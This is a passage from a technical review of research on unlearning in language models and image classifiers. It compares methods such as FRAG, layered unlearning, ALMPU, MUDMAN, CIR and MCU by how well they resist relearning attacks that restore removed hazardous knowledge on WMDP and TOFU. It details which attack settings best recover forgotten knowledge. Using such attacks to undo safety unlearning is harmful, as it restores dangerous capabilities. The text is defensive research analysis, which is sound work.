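If surviving an activation attack is a poor guide to whether a model will resist relearning, a measurement of its weights might be a better one. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, looked for such a measurement in image classifiers small enough to retrain without the forget set. In their main experiment, they tried to unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which a model tends to misclassify unless it has trained on them. A model retrained without these pictures classified about half of them correctly.

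Several unlearning methods also brought accuracy down to about 50%. Fine-tuning on only the retained pictures then raised it to nearly 100%. The retrained model stayed at about 50% under the same attack, so the recovery can't have come from what the retained pictures taught. The effect was somewhat weaker when the attacker used pictures the model had never trained on.

The methods that failed had barely moved the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues measured the distance

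$$d = \lVert \theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{original}} \rVert_2$$

and found that models farther from the original generally resisted relearning better. They also tried mixing the two sets of weights in different proportions and looking for a drop in accuracy along the way. A drop means that no straight path of good models connects the two. Resistant models tended to show one, but distance was the more reliable predictor. A method designed to create such a drop moved the weights relatively little and resisted attacks less well than methods that increased distance.

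Two simple methods did best. One adds random noise to every weight and then repairs the model by fine-tuning on the retain set. The other rewards distance from the original weights, like the weight divergence regularization that Wybitul and colleagues tested. TAR, applied after an initial round of unlearning, added no resistance. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures, so some of the distance came from damage to the rest of the model.

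The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) moves a network's weights in a similar way, by repeatedly mixing them with randomly initialised ones. UNDO also increases the distance because it shrinks the weights before repairing the model.

The two-weight network shows why distance can't be enough to make relearning slow. Moving the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 1) covers a distance of 1, and relearning takes 1.2 units of time. Moving them from (1, 1) to (0, 3) covers a distance of 2.2, but relearning takes only 0.18 units because the larger surviving weight speeds it up.

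### Which weights moved

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection for language models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. They added random noise to every MLP weight of a 14-billion-parameter model until it was almost as far from the original as a model they had unlearned by pruning. Its accuracy on cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. The noise had removed almost no knowledge for a relearning attack to recover, so the distance would be a misleading measure of robustness.

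Their alternative, the forget–retain alignment gap (FRAG), measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter more for forgotten text than for retained text. For the weight $W_{ij}$, which multiplies input *j* of a layer, they define

$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^f_j}{x^r_j+\epsilon}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x^r_j}{x^f_j+\epsilon}$$

where $x^f_j$ and $x^r_j$ are the typical sizes of that input on forget and retain text, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *D* contains the squared change in every weight, the score is

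$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D)$$

When an attacker fine-tunes on some text, the gradient for $W_{ij}$ includes the input $x_j$ as a factor. If $x_j$ is close to zero on that text, the weight hardly changes and the edit survives. An edit might therefore outlast fine-tuning on retained text, but the protection weakens once the attacker has forget text, which activates those inputs again.

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues tested the score under the harder attack, using 30 unlearned models on TOFU. They measured recovery by extraction strength, the share of an answer the model can complete when given the beginning. FRAG had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount regained, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be perfect prediction. Without the models made by their own pruning method, the correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance.

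The advantage looks smaller in the detailed results. For the one-billion-parameter Llama, the scores printed for individual models give a correlation of about −0.6 instead of the reported −0.92, although the printed distances reproduce the reported −0.56. FRAG mainly separates pruned models from the rest. Methods that use gradients to retrain the weights all score close to zero. Among them, RMU had the highest average score but regained the most. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that the score ranks these methods only coarsely.

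Their pruning method, FRP, sets to zero the weights that matter most for forget text and least for retain text, with some preference for large weights. On TOFU, FRP regained 1.9 to 4.9 times less forgotten knowledge than RMU models of similar usefulness. This comparison is better evidence for selective edits than the correlation because it controls for general damage. On the WMDP cybersecurity questions, fine-tuning Zephyr-7B on retained text raised accuracy from 27.0% to 42.4% after RMU and from 34.4% to 37.6% after FRP. But FRP had removed less to begin with, and it lowered MMLU from 58.6% to 53.3%.

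### A single shared inhibitor

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that recovery rates in held-out relearning are high because unlearning creates one mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses all the forgotten facts together, so training on any of them removes the inhibitor and restores the rest. The shared weight *b* in the two-weight example works this way.

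Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors. With the forget set split into parts A, B and C, it has three stages:

1. Unlearn A while training the model to keep B and C.
2. Unlearn A and B while keeping C.
3. Unlearn all three.

The first stage needs an inhibitor that affects A but not B or C. If the attacker later trains on B, the inhibitors that cover B disappear, but the A-only inhibitor should remain and keep A suppressed. B and C may not stay suppressed if the attacker trains on A, since that can weaken every inhibitor at once.

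A one-layer transformer trained on sequences of three tokens behaved roughly as expected. Relearning one task raised accuracy on the other by 0.43 on average after ordinary unlearning, but by only 0.17 after layered unlearning. Most of the resistance was in the attention weights, since copying them from the layered model into the ordinary one made the ordinary model almost as resistant.

Qian and colleagues then applied the method to Zephyr-7B and WMDP, using RMU and SimNPO as the underlying unlearning methods. One attack trained on multiple-choice questions and the other on full text. The figures below are percentages, averaged over the six cases in which the attacker trained on one part and the test used another.

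| | After training on questions | After training on full text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5 | 47.3 |
| Layered RMU | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8 | 41.7 |

For RMU, the average benefit of layering falls from 4 points to less than 1 when the attacker uses full text. The benefit also depends strongly on order. When the attacker trained on questions from C, accuracy on A was 26% with layered RMU and 43% with ordinary RMU. With full text from C, it was 36% and 50%. But when the attacker trained on A, the first part, layered RMU did worse than ordinary RMU on C with either kind of data, so the defence would help an attacker who has material from that part.

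SimNPO kept its benefit of about 9 points under both attacks, so training on full text doesn't always defeat layered unlearning. A plausible explanation is that RMU disrupts the model's activations on passages of text, and training on similar passages repairs those activations directly. Some of the recovery could also come from new learning, since texts for one part of WMDP may cover facts from another.

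Layering takes more computation and careful tuning at every stage. The number of pairs of parts the model must distinguish grows from 3 with three parts to 45 with ten. Qian and colleagues used one fixed set of attack settings, which broke ordinary RMU and SimNPO but might not give the strongest attack on the layered models.

### How the attacker's choices change the ranking

Which defence looks best can depend on the choice of attack. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues attacked three unlearned versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama, varying the attack data and keeping all other settings the same. Lower extraction strength means less recovery.

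| Attacker's data | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
| Retain set | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.099 |
| Forget set | 0.038 | 0.093 | 0.090 |
| Both | 0.461 | 0.137 | 0.120 |

RMU looks the most robust to fine-tuning on the forget set or the retain set alone, but is by far the least robust to fine-tuning on both together. The forget set is small, so training on it alone takes few steps, which may partly explain the difference. The result also varies between runs of the same method, as another RMU model's score rose to 0.291 after training on the retain set alone.

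Changing the learning rate has a similar effect. With both sets and a rate of 0.000005, RMU reached 0.047, the lowest of the three models. Doubling the rate raised it to 0.461, the highest. At 0.0001, all three finished close to 0.13 because the attack had damaged them too badly to recover much. Plain gradient descent recovered almost nothing at that rate, while Adagrad, another optimiser that rescales gradients, brought RMU to 0.597 and FRP to 0.137.

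More training doesn't always help the attacker. In a TOFU experiment in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024), the attack became less successful after 40 steps on every unlearned model. With suitable settings, though, longer training worked against all three methods that Chen, Hsieh and colleagues attacked. After ten passes through both sets, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. A model that had never seen the forgotten authors reached 0.365 under the same attack, so a good deal of the recovery could have been new learning.

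The material to forget can matter as much as the attack. *UNO* (2025) tested relearning in image generators that had unlearned one class of image, using 20 examples and 50 updates. After the attack, every unlearned model produced less of the forgotten class than a retrained model did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. These were single runs, but they show that a ranking based on one dataset may not hold on another.

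A fair comparison therefore has to search for the best attack on each model separately, as an attacker would. *TamperBench* (2026) provides tools for this. It includes both fine-tuning and latent attacks, and tries a range of settings for each attack on each model.

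## What has been tried in combination, and what each part added

In the two-weight network, latent adversarial training helped after a cut because it shrank the weight that the cut had left alone. Limited searches found no published study that ablates learned pathways or prunes groups of weights in a language model, adds latent adversarial training and then measures relearning, though one may exist. Most of the methods described so far use only one of the two parts. MANSU, for example, edits located layers but doesn't simulate an attacker, while AGT-AO trains against a simulated attacker but doesn't target a particular structure in the model.

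A few other studies come closer to combining the two approaches, and most of them measured the effect of leaving out one part. Some of the methods target components, such as attention heads or single weights. Others target directions in the model's activations, which are patterns across many neurons. Suppose a model represents one idea by the sum of two neurons and another by their difference. Each neuron then carries both ideas, so separating them requires choosing a direction instead of a neuron.

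### Perturbing selected attention heads

The closest attempt comes from Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, a paper at the 2026 AAAI conference. Their method, ALMPU (Adaptive Localized Memory Perturbation Unlearning), first looks for the attention heads that matter most for the forget text. It freezes the model and multiplies each head's output *z* by adjustable factors:

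$$z \leftarrow (1 + A) \odot z$$

The operator ⊙ multiplies each entry of *z* by its own factor. Training adjusts *A* to make the forget text more probable, with a penalty that keeps most factors near zero. ALMPU then selects the heads with the largest factors. In Zephyr-7B, the highest scores were concentrated in layers 5 to 9.

The second phase alternates between two steps. One step updates the weights with RMU's forget and retain losses. The other holds the weights fixed and looks for a perturbation $\delta_h$ to each selected head's output that brings the model's predictions on forget text back to those of the original model:

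$$\min_{\delta}\; \text{MSE}\big(p_{\theta,\delta},\; p_{\text{original}}\big) + \lambda \sum_h \lVert \delta_h \rVert^2$$

MSE is the mean squared error between the two sets of predictions. The search resembles the attack in latent adversarial training, but each head has one perturbation for all passages, and a penalty rather than a fixed bound limits its size. An attacker who must use the same perturbations for every passage is probably weaker than one who can choose new ones for each.

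The selected heads determine where the simulated attacker acts but not what the model unlearns, because ALMPU doesn't cut them and leaves RMU's forget loss unchanged. ALMPU is therefore closer to latent adversarial training at a chosen location than to a structured target with a defence added.

The printed algorithm also fails to apply the attacker's perturbations when it updates the weights, so the perturbations have no effect on training and the result should be an ordinary RMU model. Elsewhere, Tian and Zhou explain that the model must learn to forget in a way that holds up under the perturbations, which would require applying them during the weight updates. The code may do this, because the results differ from RMU's.

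The relearning attack fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on up to 50 samples from the biology forget corpus. The table gives percentage accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, converted from the paper's measure, which is 100 minus accuracy. The original model scored 64.6%. In the last row, the perturbations cover all layers, with no selection.

| | No attack | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples | 50 samples |
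|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.1 | 40.8 | 48.4 | 61.8 | 63.9 |
| ALMPU | 29.9 | 29.1 | 33.3 | 45.4 | 57.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 27.9 | 53.5 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Gradient ascent with perturbations | 31.6 | 44.7 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 62.6 |

ALMPU's advantage over RMU was 15 points after relearning on 10 samples and 6 points after 50. The two methods started within a point of each other, so deeper initial forgetting can't explain the difference. After 50 samples, ALMPU had regained about 80% of the accuracy it had lost, and the largest attack was also the most successful, so more samples might have closed the remaining gap. Adding perturbations without selection helped gradient ascent by 8 points after 10 samples but only 1 point after 50.

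To measure what selection added, Tian and Zhou perturbed different sets of heads in the layer where RMU acts. After an attack with 50 samples, accuracy was 57.8% with the selected heads, 61.8% with a random quarter of the heads and 56.9% with all of them. Selection did better than the random quarter but slightly worse than perturbing every head. It did improve the initial forgetting, since accuracy before the attack was 29.9% with the selected heads and 36.1% with all of them. Tian and Zhou don't give the number of selected heads, so the random quarter may not be the same size as the selected set.

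The choice of layer mattered too. Perturbing late layers gave 63.6% accuracy after 50 samples, almost the same as plain RMU's 63.9%. RMU measures its loss at layer 7 of this model, so perturbing later layers can't affect that loss and was unlikely to help.

ALMPU's advantage depended on what the attacker trained on. When the attacker used up to 500 samples of general Wikipedia text, ALMPU and RMU both stayed between 29% and 32%, and RMU was marginally lower after 500. RMU therefore already resisted harmless fine-tuning data in Tian and Zhou's test, although they present such data as a central threat. They also applied the model's output layer to the activations after each block to check whether the answer appeared at an intermediate stage. ALMPU and RMU both stayed near chance after every block, so this test could not distinguish the model that relearned quickly from the one that relearned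 slowly.

The cause of the slower relearning is uncertain because two measurements are missing. Tian and Zhou report no general ability scores, and a model with more general damage might relearn more slowly for that reason alone. They also did not test the selected heads without perturbations, for instance by letting RMU change only those heads. The results show that perturbations at well-chosen heads can delay relearning, but not that making the forget target structural adds anything.

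### Masked updates with simulated relearning

Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, do restrict which weights unlearning can change. They allow an unlearning update only if it would also help the model on the retain set. If $g_u$ is the unlearning gradient for a weight and $g_r$ the retain gradient, the update uses

$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } g_u \text{ and } g_r \text{ have the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

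MUDMAN changes a weight only when its unlearning and retain gradients have the same sign. For three weights with unlearning gradients of 2, −1 and 3 and retain gradients of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1, only the first weight changes. MUDMAN uses a running average of retain gradients so that the selection doesn't depend on a single batch. About half the weights qualify at any step. The mask is structural only in a loose sense, since it selects weights again at every step and doesn't try to find a circuit.

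The defence simulates relearning on a copy of the model, as TAR does. Sondej and colleagues suggest that ordinary unlearning soon makes an unwanted circuit inactive, after which gradients can't be used to find what is left of it. The two-weight network had the same problem. Fine-tuning the copy reactivates the circuit, so unlearning can continue.

MUDMAN also scales every unlearning gradient to a constant length, because the gradients otherwise shrink late in training. In the main experiments, it changes only the first weight matrix of each MLP layer, or the gating matrix in models that have one. These matrices can switch an MLP neuron off, and an inactive neuron passes no gradient to its incoming or outgoing weights, so it is hard to reactivate by fine-tuning. Most current models use smooth activation functions, which make the gradient close to zero rather than exactly zero.

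Sondej and colleagues tested unlearning Python on three models with 14 million to about one billion parameters. They separately unlearned molecular biology text and measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. They ran hundreds of trials for each version of the method, each with a fixed amount of unlearning and a fixed relearning attack. They rejected trials that damaged the model too much, which in the biology test meant losing more than one percentage point on MMLU.

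Removing the mask worsened the results most, and the mask accounted for most of MUDMAN's reported 40% improvement over TAR. Removing simulated relearning or the constant gradient length usually worsened the results too, but made no significant difference in some of the Python tests. All three parts clearly helped on the biology questions. So restricting the update and simulating an attacker can each improve the result after relearning when the other is present, which is encouraging for the general idea of combining them.

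Some of the mask's benefit probably comes from better retention. A masked update does less damage, so the method can unlearn more aggressively before reaching the limit. That is useful to a developer, but it does not show that the weights the mask selects are harder to restore. The search also chose each method's settings by their performance after the same attack used for scoring. This treats the methods equally but leaves open how they would perform against a longer attack or a different learning rate. Sondej and colleagues also modified TAR by removing its initial step of adding noise to representations. They list held-out relearning as a test still to be done.

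How much simulated relearning helped also depended on what the model had to forget. In an experiment on unlearning cruelty, it didn't help, but the mask helped somewhat. Sondej and colleagues suggest that the tendency to give cruel answers may be shallower than skill or knowledge.

### Direct cuts in the MUDMAN experiments

Before settling on this design, Sondej and colleagues tried dozens of others on the 14-million-parameter model with Python as the target, and they describe the failures in an appendix. Two of these removed parts of the model directly: one removed the MLP neurons that were most active on Python and least active on other text, and the other removed single weights, ranked by the product of the activation entering the weight and the activation it feeds. Removing weights worked far better than removing neurons, but ordinary gradient-based unlearning worked better than either.

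This is a bad sign for cuts alone, though not necessarily for cuts combined with a defence against relearning. Sondej and colleagues tested most of the components in isolation, often without simulated relearning, and acknowledge that they "may have missed some synergies". They also used simple activation scores, rather than a learned mask, to choose what to cut.

Another failed design located the unwanted circuit only once, by summing the gradients over the forget set before unlearning began. It then kept applying that fixed sum through the usual mask. This worked about as well as simulated relearning at first, but later the precomputed circuit seemed to go out of date. This fits Chen and colleagues' finding that circuits move during training.

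The appendix also describes several attempts to make relearning gradients vanish, for example by silencing the activations that feed a weight or arranging a neuron's outgoing weights so that its activity no longer affects the loss. Such a model would in theory be hard to retrain, but simpler methods that relied on gradients did better in practice.

### Removing shared directions from the update

Three months later, Sondej and Yang proposed a different kind of restriction in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They argue that unlearning is fragile because it damages representations that many facts share, so an attacker who trains on other facts repairs those representations and restores the forgotten facts. In one example with a small Llama model, the update for unlearning that Paris is the capital of France acted 84% as strongly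 against the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

The reason lies in how a layer learns. If a layer receives activations *a* and a gradient *g* arrives at its output, one step changes its weights by

$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a^\top$$

where η is the learning rate. On another text with activations *b*, the layer's output then changes by $-\eta\, g\,(a \cdot b)$. Activations on different facts have a lot in common, so the product $a \cdot b$ is usually large and the other text suffers too.

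CIR subtracts the common part before it computes the update. It finds the average activation and the principal components, which are the directions along which activations vary most, and removes them:

$$a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (a' \cdot v_i)\, v_i, \qquad a' = a - (a \cdot m)\, m$$

Here *m* is the direction of the average and each $v_i$ is a principal component. If *a* = (3, 4), *b* = (5, 0), and the shared direction is (1, 0), then $a \cdot b$ is 15 before the subtraction. Afterwards, $a_{\text{pure}}$ is (0, 4) and $a_{\text{pure}} \cdot b$ is 0, so the update no longer affects the other text. CIR removes the average and 24 components from the activations, then the average and 36 components from the gradients.

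The CIR paper also compares this approach with masks like MUDMAN's. For the Paris example, Sondej and Yang used a third fact, about Rome, to predict which updates would harm Madrid. Masking single weights left 33% as much disruption as intended forgetting, while masking whole rows and columns of the update left 5%. The earlier finding that removing single weights works better than removing neurons came from deleting parts of the model, whereas this experiment filters an update, so the two results need not conflict. Sondej and Yang still found rows and columns too coarse, since one neuron can take part in several representations, so they moved to directions.

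Sondej and Yang measured how much CIR and the choice of loss each contributed on Llama-3.1-8B. They changed layers 6 to 12 in every version and attacked each one with held-out relearning on the cybersecurity questions. With a loss from Circuit Breakers, which pushes activations away from their original values, accuracy after the attack was 57.2%. Adding CIR lowered it to 43.7%. Replacing the loss with MLP breaking, which acts on the outputs of MLP layers, lowered it further to 37.4%. The result for the full method also depended on which layers were changed, varying from 37.4% to 48.2% across five layer ranges.

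A later experiment in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* better indicates the size of CIR's effect, because Sondej and Yang's baselines achieved almost nothing. After an attack that trained only on other facts, MLP breaking with CIR scored 29.7% on biology and 37.2% on cybersecurity, compared with 64.0% and 57.6% for the original model.

CIR did this with very little damage. Sondej and Yang stopped it once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%, but let the baselines run until it had risen by 3%. In 50 runs of CIR variants, the attack restored accuracy at most to its level when disruption began, so the forgetting achieved before that point survived. On this account, a structured update resists relearning because it leaves shared representations alone, so the attacker has nothing general to repair. The update wouldn't need to destroy a circuit to have this effect.

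The evidence covers fewer than 350 short facts. The method also assumes that common representations are irrelevant, which would fail for a tendency such as deception that appears across many kinds of text. It may also be less effective in other languages. In the Paris example, the update carried over at about 50% to German and Spanish but only 16% to Russian and 4% to Portuguese.

### Moving the change to minor components

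The minor-components method, MCU, builds on the same observation. In its experiments, unlearning mostly changed a model's activations along the few dominant principal components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Activations along the remaining components changed less but also recovered less.

In a simplified linear model of training, the share of the change that an attacker reverses along component *k* is approximately

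$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\, T}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along that component, *T* is the number of relearning steps, and *c* is a constant. If $c\,\sigma_k^2\,T$ is 3 for a dominant component, the attacker reverses 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the attacker reverses only 3% in the same time. By this formula, an attacker with a hundred times as many steps would reach 95% there as well. The designers argue that even a patient attacker would fail, because the gradients from different training examples would cancel along such components, but that argument depends on further assumptions about how examples vary.

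MCU removes the average and the dominant components from the activations before computing the forget loss, which changes what the loss penalises. CIR filters the update, which is a separate step, so a developer can use both.

The best evidence for MCU comes from comparing models at matched forgetting. Adding MCU to CIR lowered accuracy after relearning from 38.9% to 32.6% on cybersecurity and from 29.6% to 25.4% on biology. The models had almost the same loss on Wikipedia text, so better retention can't explain this difference. In another control, removing the same number of random directions instead gave about the same result as CIR alone, so the choice of directions mattered. Few studies have shown this as clearly for the choice of components.

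In another test, an attacker trained the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on some of the facts. Accuracy on the other cybersecurity facts rose to 35.8% with CIR alone and 28.7% with MCU added. Anyone who has the original model does not need this attack, but the test is a useful check that MCU does not simply hide the activations from ordinary fine-tuning.

### Adding a weight-space defence to a structured update

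An appendix table in the same paper is the closest thing to a test of whether the gains from structure and from a defence add together. It reports results for sharpness-aware minimisation with and without CIR, for two forget losses and three sets of facts. The figures below are percentage accuracy on held-out questions after relearning.

| Forget loss and facts | Neither | Sharpness-aware | CIR | CIR and sharpness-aware | CIR and MCU |
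|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, cybersecurity | 54.6 | 53.5 | 50.5 | 49.2 | 43.3 |
| RMU, biology | 49.8 | 49.0 | 47.6 | 33.0 | 39.5 |
| RMU, event years | 64.3 | 65.6 | 37.4 | 36.6 | 33.7 |
| MLP breaking, cybersecurity | 55.8 | 47.4 | 37.2 | 28.5 | 31.6 |
| MLP breaking, biology | 58.8 | 48.5 | 29.7 | 31.4 | 26.4 |
| MLP breaking, event years | 51.5 | 47.4 | 39.4 | 36.9 | 30.9 |

CIR alone lowered accuracy after relearning by an average of 15.5 points. Sharpness-aware training lowered it by an average of 3.9 points without CIR and 4.4 points with it, so the two gains were roughly additive.

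Around that average, the effect of adding sharpness-aware training to CIR ranged from 1.7 points worse to 14.6 points better. The largest gain, for RMU on biology, came with a fall in MMLU from 63.7% to 57.2%, so general damage to the model may have contributed. The result for MLP breaking on cybersecurity is more convincing, because accuracy after relearning fell from 37.2% to 28.5% while MMLU stayed at about 65%, even though the model had started six points higher. This was the best result on the cybersecurity questions, ahead of MCU. For MLP breaking on biology, CIR had already brought accuracy close to chance, which left little room for a second gain.

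Adding MCU to CIR helped in all six cases, by 6.1 points on average. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* concludes that MCU is the more reliable addition, and these figures support that. But without CIR, MCU usually lowered accuracy by only one to four points.

The smaller differences may be noise. The held-out fifth of the questions had only about 29 in biology and 41 in cybersecurity, so one biology question is worth 3 or 4 points. The number of components MCU removes was also chosen by looking at accuracy after relearning, which favours MCU. At one setting on biology, MCU finished at 36.7%, worse than CIR alone. The row for MLP breaking with sharpness-aware training is identical for cybersecurity and event years in every column, including MMLU, so at least one of the two is probably a copying error. Leaving out both would not change the overall pattern of results.

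This table shows that adding a defence to a structured update can help, at least for some losses and subjects. It doesn't test the original proposal, which selects pathways and uses latent adversarial training to perturb activations. The methods tested here were CIR, which selects directions, and sharpness-aware training, which perturbs weights.

### An adversary that reads activations

A simulated adversary can also try to read the model's activations instead of perturbing them. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, use this idea to remove toxic writing. Their method, REPO, takes pairs of toxic and harmless continuations of the same prompt. A small network called a discriminator looks at the activations for each token and tries to tell which kind of continuation it came from, while the language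 model learns to make the two indistinguishable:

$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{D}\; \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\, L_{D}(\theta)$$

The discriminator *D* is trained to minimize its classification error $L_D$, while the model is trained to maximize it. The retain term keeps the model's predictions on harmless text close to the original ones, and α sets the balance.

REPO doesn't start with a structured target, although it does require choosing which layer feeds the discriminator, and the experiments used the last block. The changes were nevertheless concentrated in the later layers, at the toxic tokens, and in neurons strongly associated with toxicity. When the discriminator received averages over groups of tokens instead, the changes spread out and the balance between detoxification and fluency got worse.

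After fine-tuning on ten toxic examples, REPO models stayed less toxic than those from the other methods. On general prompts, this fine-tuning raised the average toxicity of GPT-2 Medium from 0.206 to 0.294 for the REPO model and from 0.230 to 0.377 for the NPO model. The original model scored 0.513. On the paired data, however, toxicity rose by similar amounts, 0.053 for REPO and 0.059 for NPO, so much of REPO's lower final score there came from starting lower. Fine-tuning on 1,000 harmless examples barely changed the scores for REPO or NPO, so that attack doesn't help compare them.

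The comparisons that remove or change a part of REPO measured toxicity before any attack, so they don't show which part slowed relearning. For example, a discriminator with two layers lowered toxicity on general prompts to 0.191, while one with a single layer lowered it to 0.240. The relearning attack was also small, with only ten examples, and toxicity is a tendency, so the result may not carry over to stored facts. If the later layers changed most, the earlier ones may still represent much of what they did before REPO, as in the experiment with birthdays in the first half of a model.

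### Pathways in a biased image classifier

*Easy to Learn, Yet Hard to Forget* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of robustness from the missing experiment, although its method is described in the most similar terms. It studies image classifiers that have learned a misleading shortcut, such as recognising waterbirds by the water behind them. When a developer tries to make such a model forget waterbirds, it may forget the connection with water instead, and its accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land can then rise.

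Their method, CUPID, first measures how much a small change to the weights raises the loss on each image:

$$\omega(x) = L(\theta + \Delta,\, x) - L(\theta,\, x)$$

Images that rely on the shortcut tend to have low sharpness, so CUPID treats the sharpest few per cent as examples of the bird itself. It then divides the weights into two sets, which it calls "pathways" although they are not connections between components. The causal pathway contains large weights for which the loss on those images curves sharply, and the bias pathway contains the rest. Finally, CUPID splits the unlearning gradient into two parts and applies one to each pathway, giving sharper images more influence on the causal part.

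Kwon and colleagues added the three stages of their method one at a time on a bird dataset. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 35.0% with plain gradient ascent to 20.4% after separating the images, 14.6% after adding the weight mask and 6.9% with the full method. Accuracy on the other class dropped to 91.3% at the first stage and returned to 99.5% with the mask, so the mask improved both forgetting and retention. The intermediate figures may be unreliable, because the paper reports lower accuracy on the best-remembered subgroup than on the whole class, which is impossible if both cover the same images.

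CUPID uses sharpness to sort and weight examples. Unlike sharpness-aware unlearning, it does not train the model to stay unlearned when its weights change. Kwon and colleagues demonstrate robustness to bias in the data, but their main experiments do not include a relearning attack. Their finding still matters for locating a circuit from a forget set, because if the examples share a superficial feature, the search may find the pathway for that feature, and unlearning may then leave the knowledge itself in place.

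### The attempts compared

Gains are in percentage points of accuracy after relearning, unless the table gives another unit. The gains for CIR combined with a second method are averages over the six cases above.

| Method | Structure | Defence | Relearning attack | Gain from structure | Gain from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMPU | Components: selected heads, as the place to attack | Learned perturbations to those heads | Up to 50 samples from the forget corpus | 4.0 over a random quarter of heads, but 0.9 worse than using all heads | 6.1 over RMU, with selection included |
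| MUDMAN | Components: a changing mask over single weights in chosen MLP matrices | Simulated relearning | Fixed fine-tuning on forget data | Most of the improvement over TAR | Clear on biology, mixed on Python |
| CIR | Directions: shared ones removed from the update | None | Held-out facts | 13.5 in the test on layers 6 to 12 | Not applicable |
| CIR with sharpness-aware training | Directions | Perturbed weights | Held-out facts | 15.5 | 4.4, ranging from a loss of 1.7 to a gain of 14.6 |
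| CIR with MCU | Directions: also removed from the loss | None | Held-out facts | 6.1 beyond CIR | Not applicable |
| REPO | No target chosen in advance | A discriminator that reads activations | 10 toxic or 1,000 harmless examples | Not measured | Not measured separately |
| CUPID | Components: a mask over weights | None against relearning | None | 5.8 lower accuracy on the forgotten class, before any attack | Not applicable |
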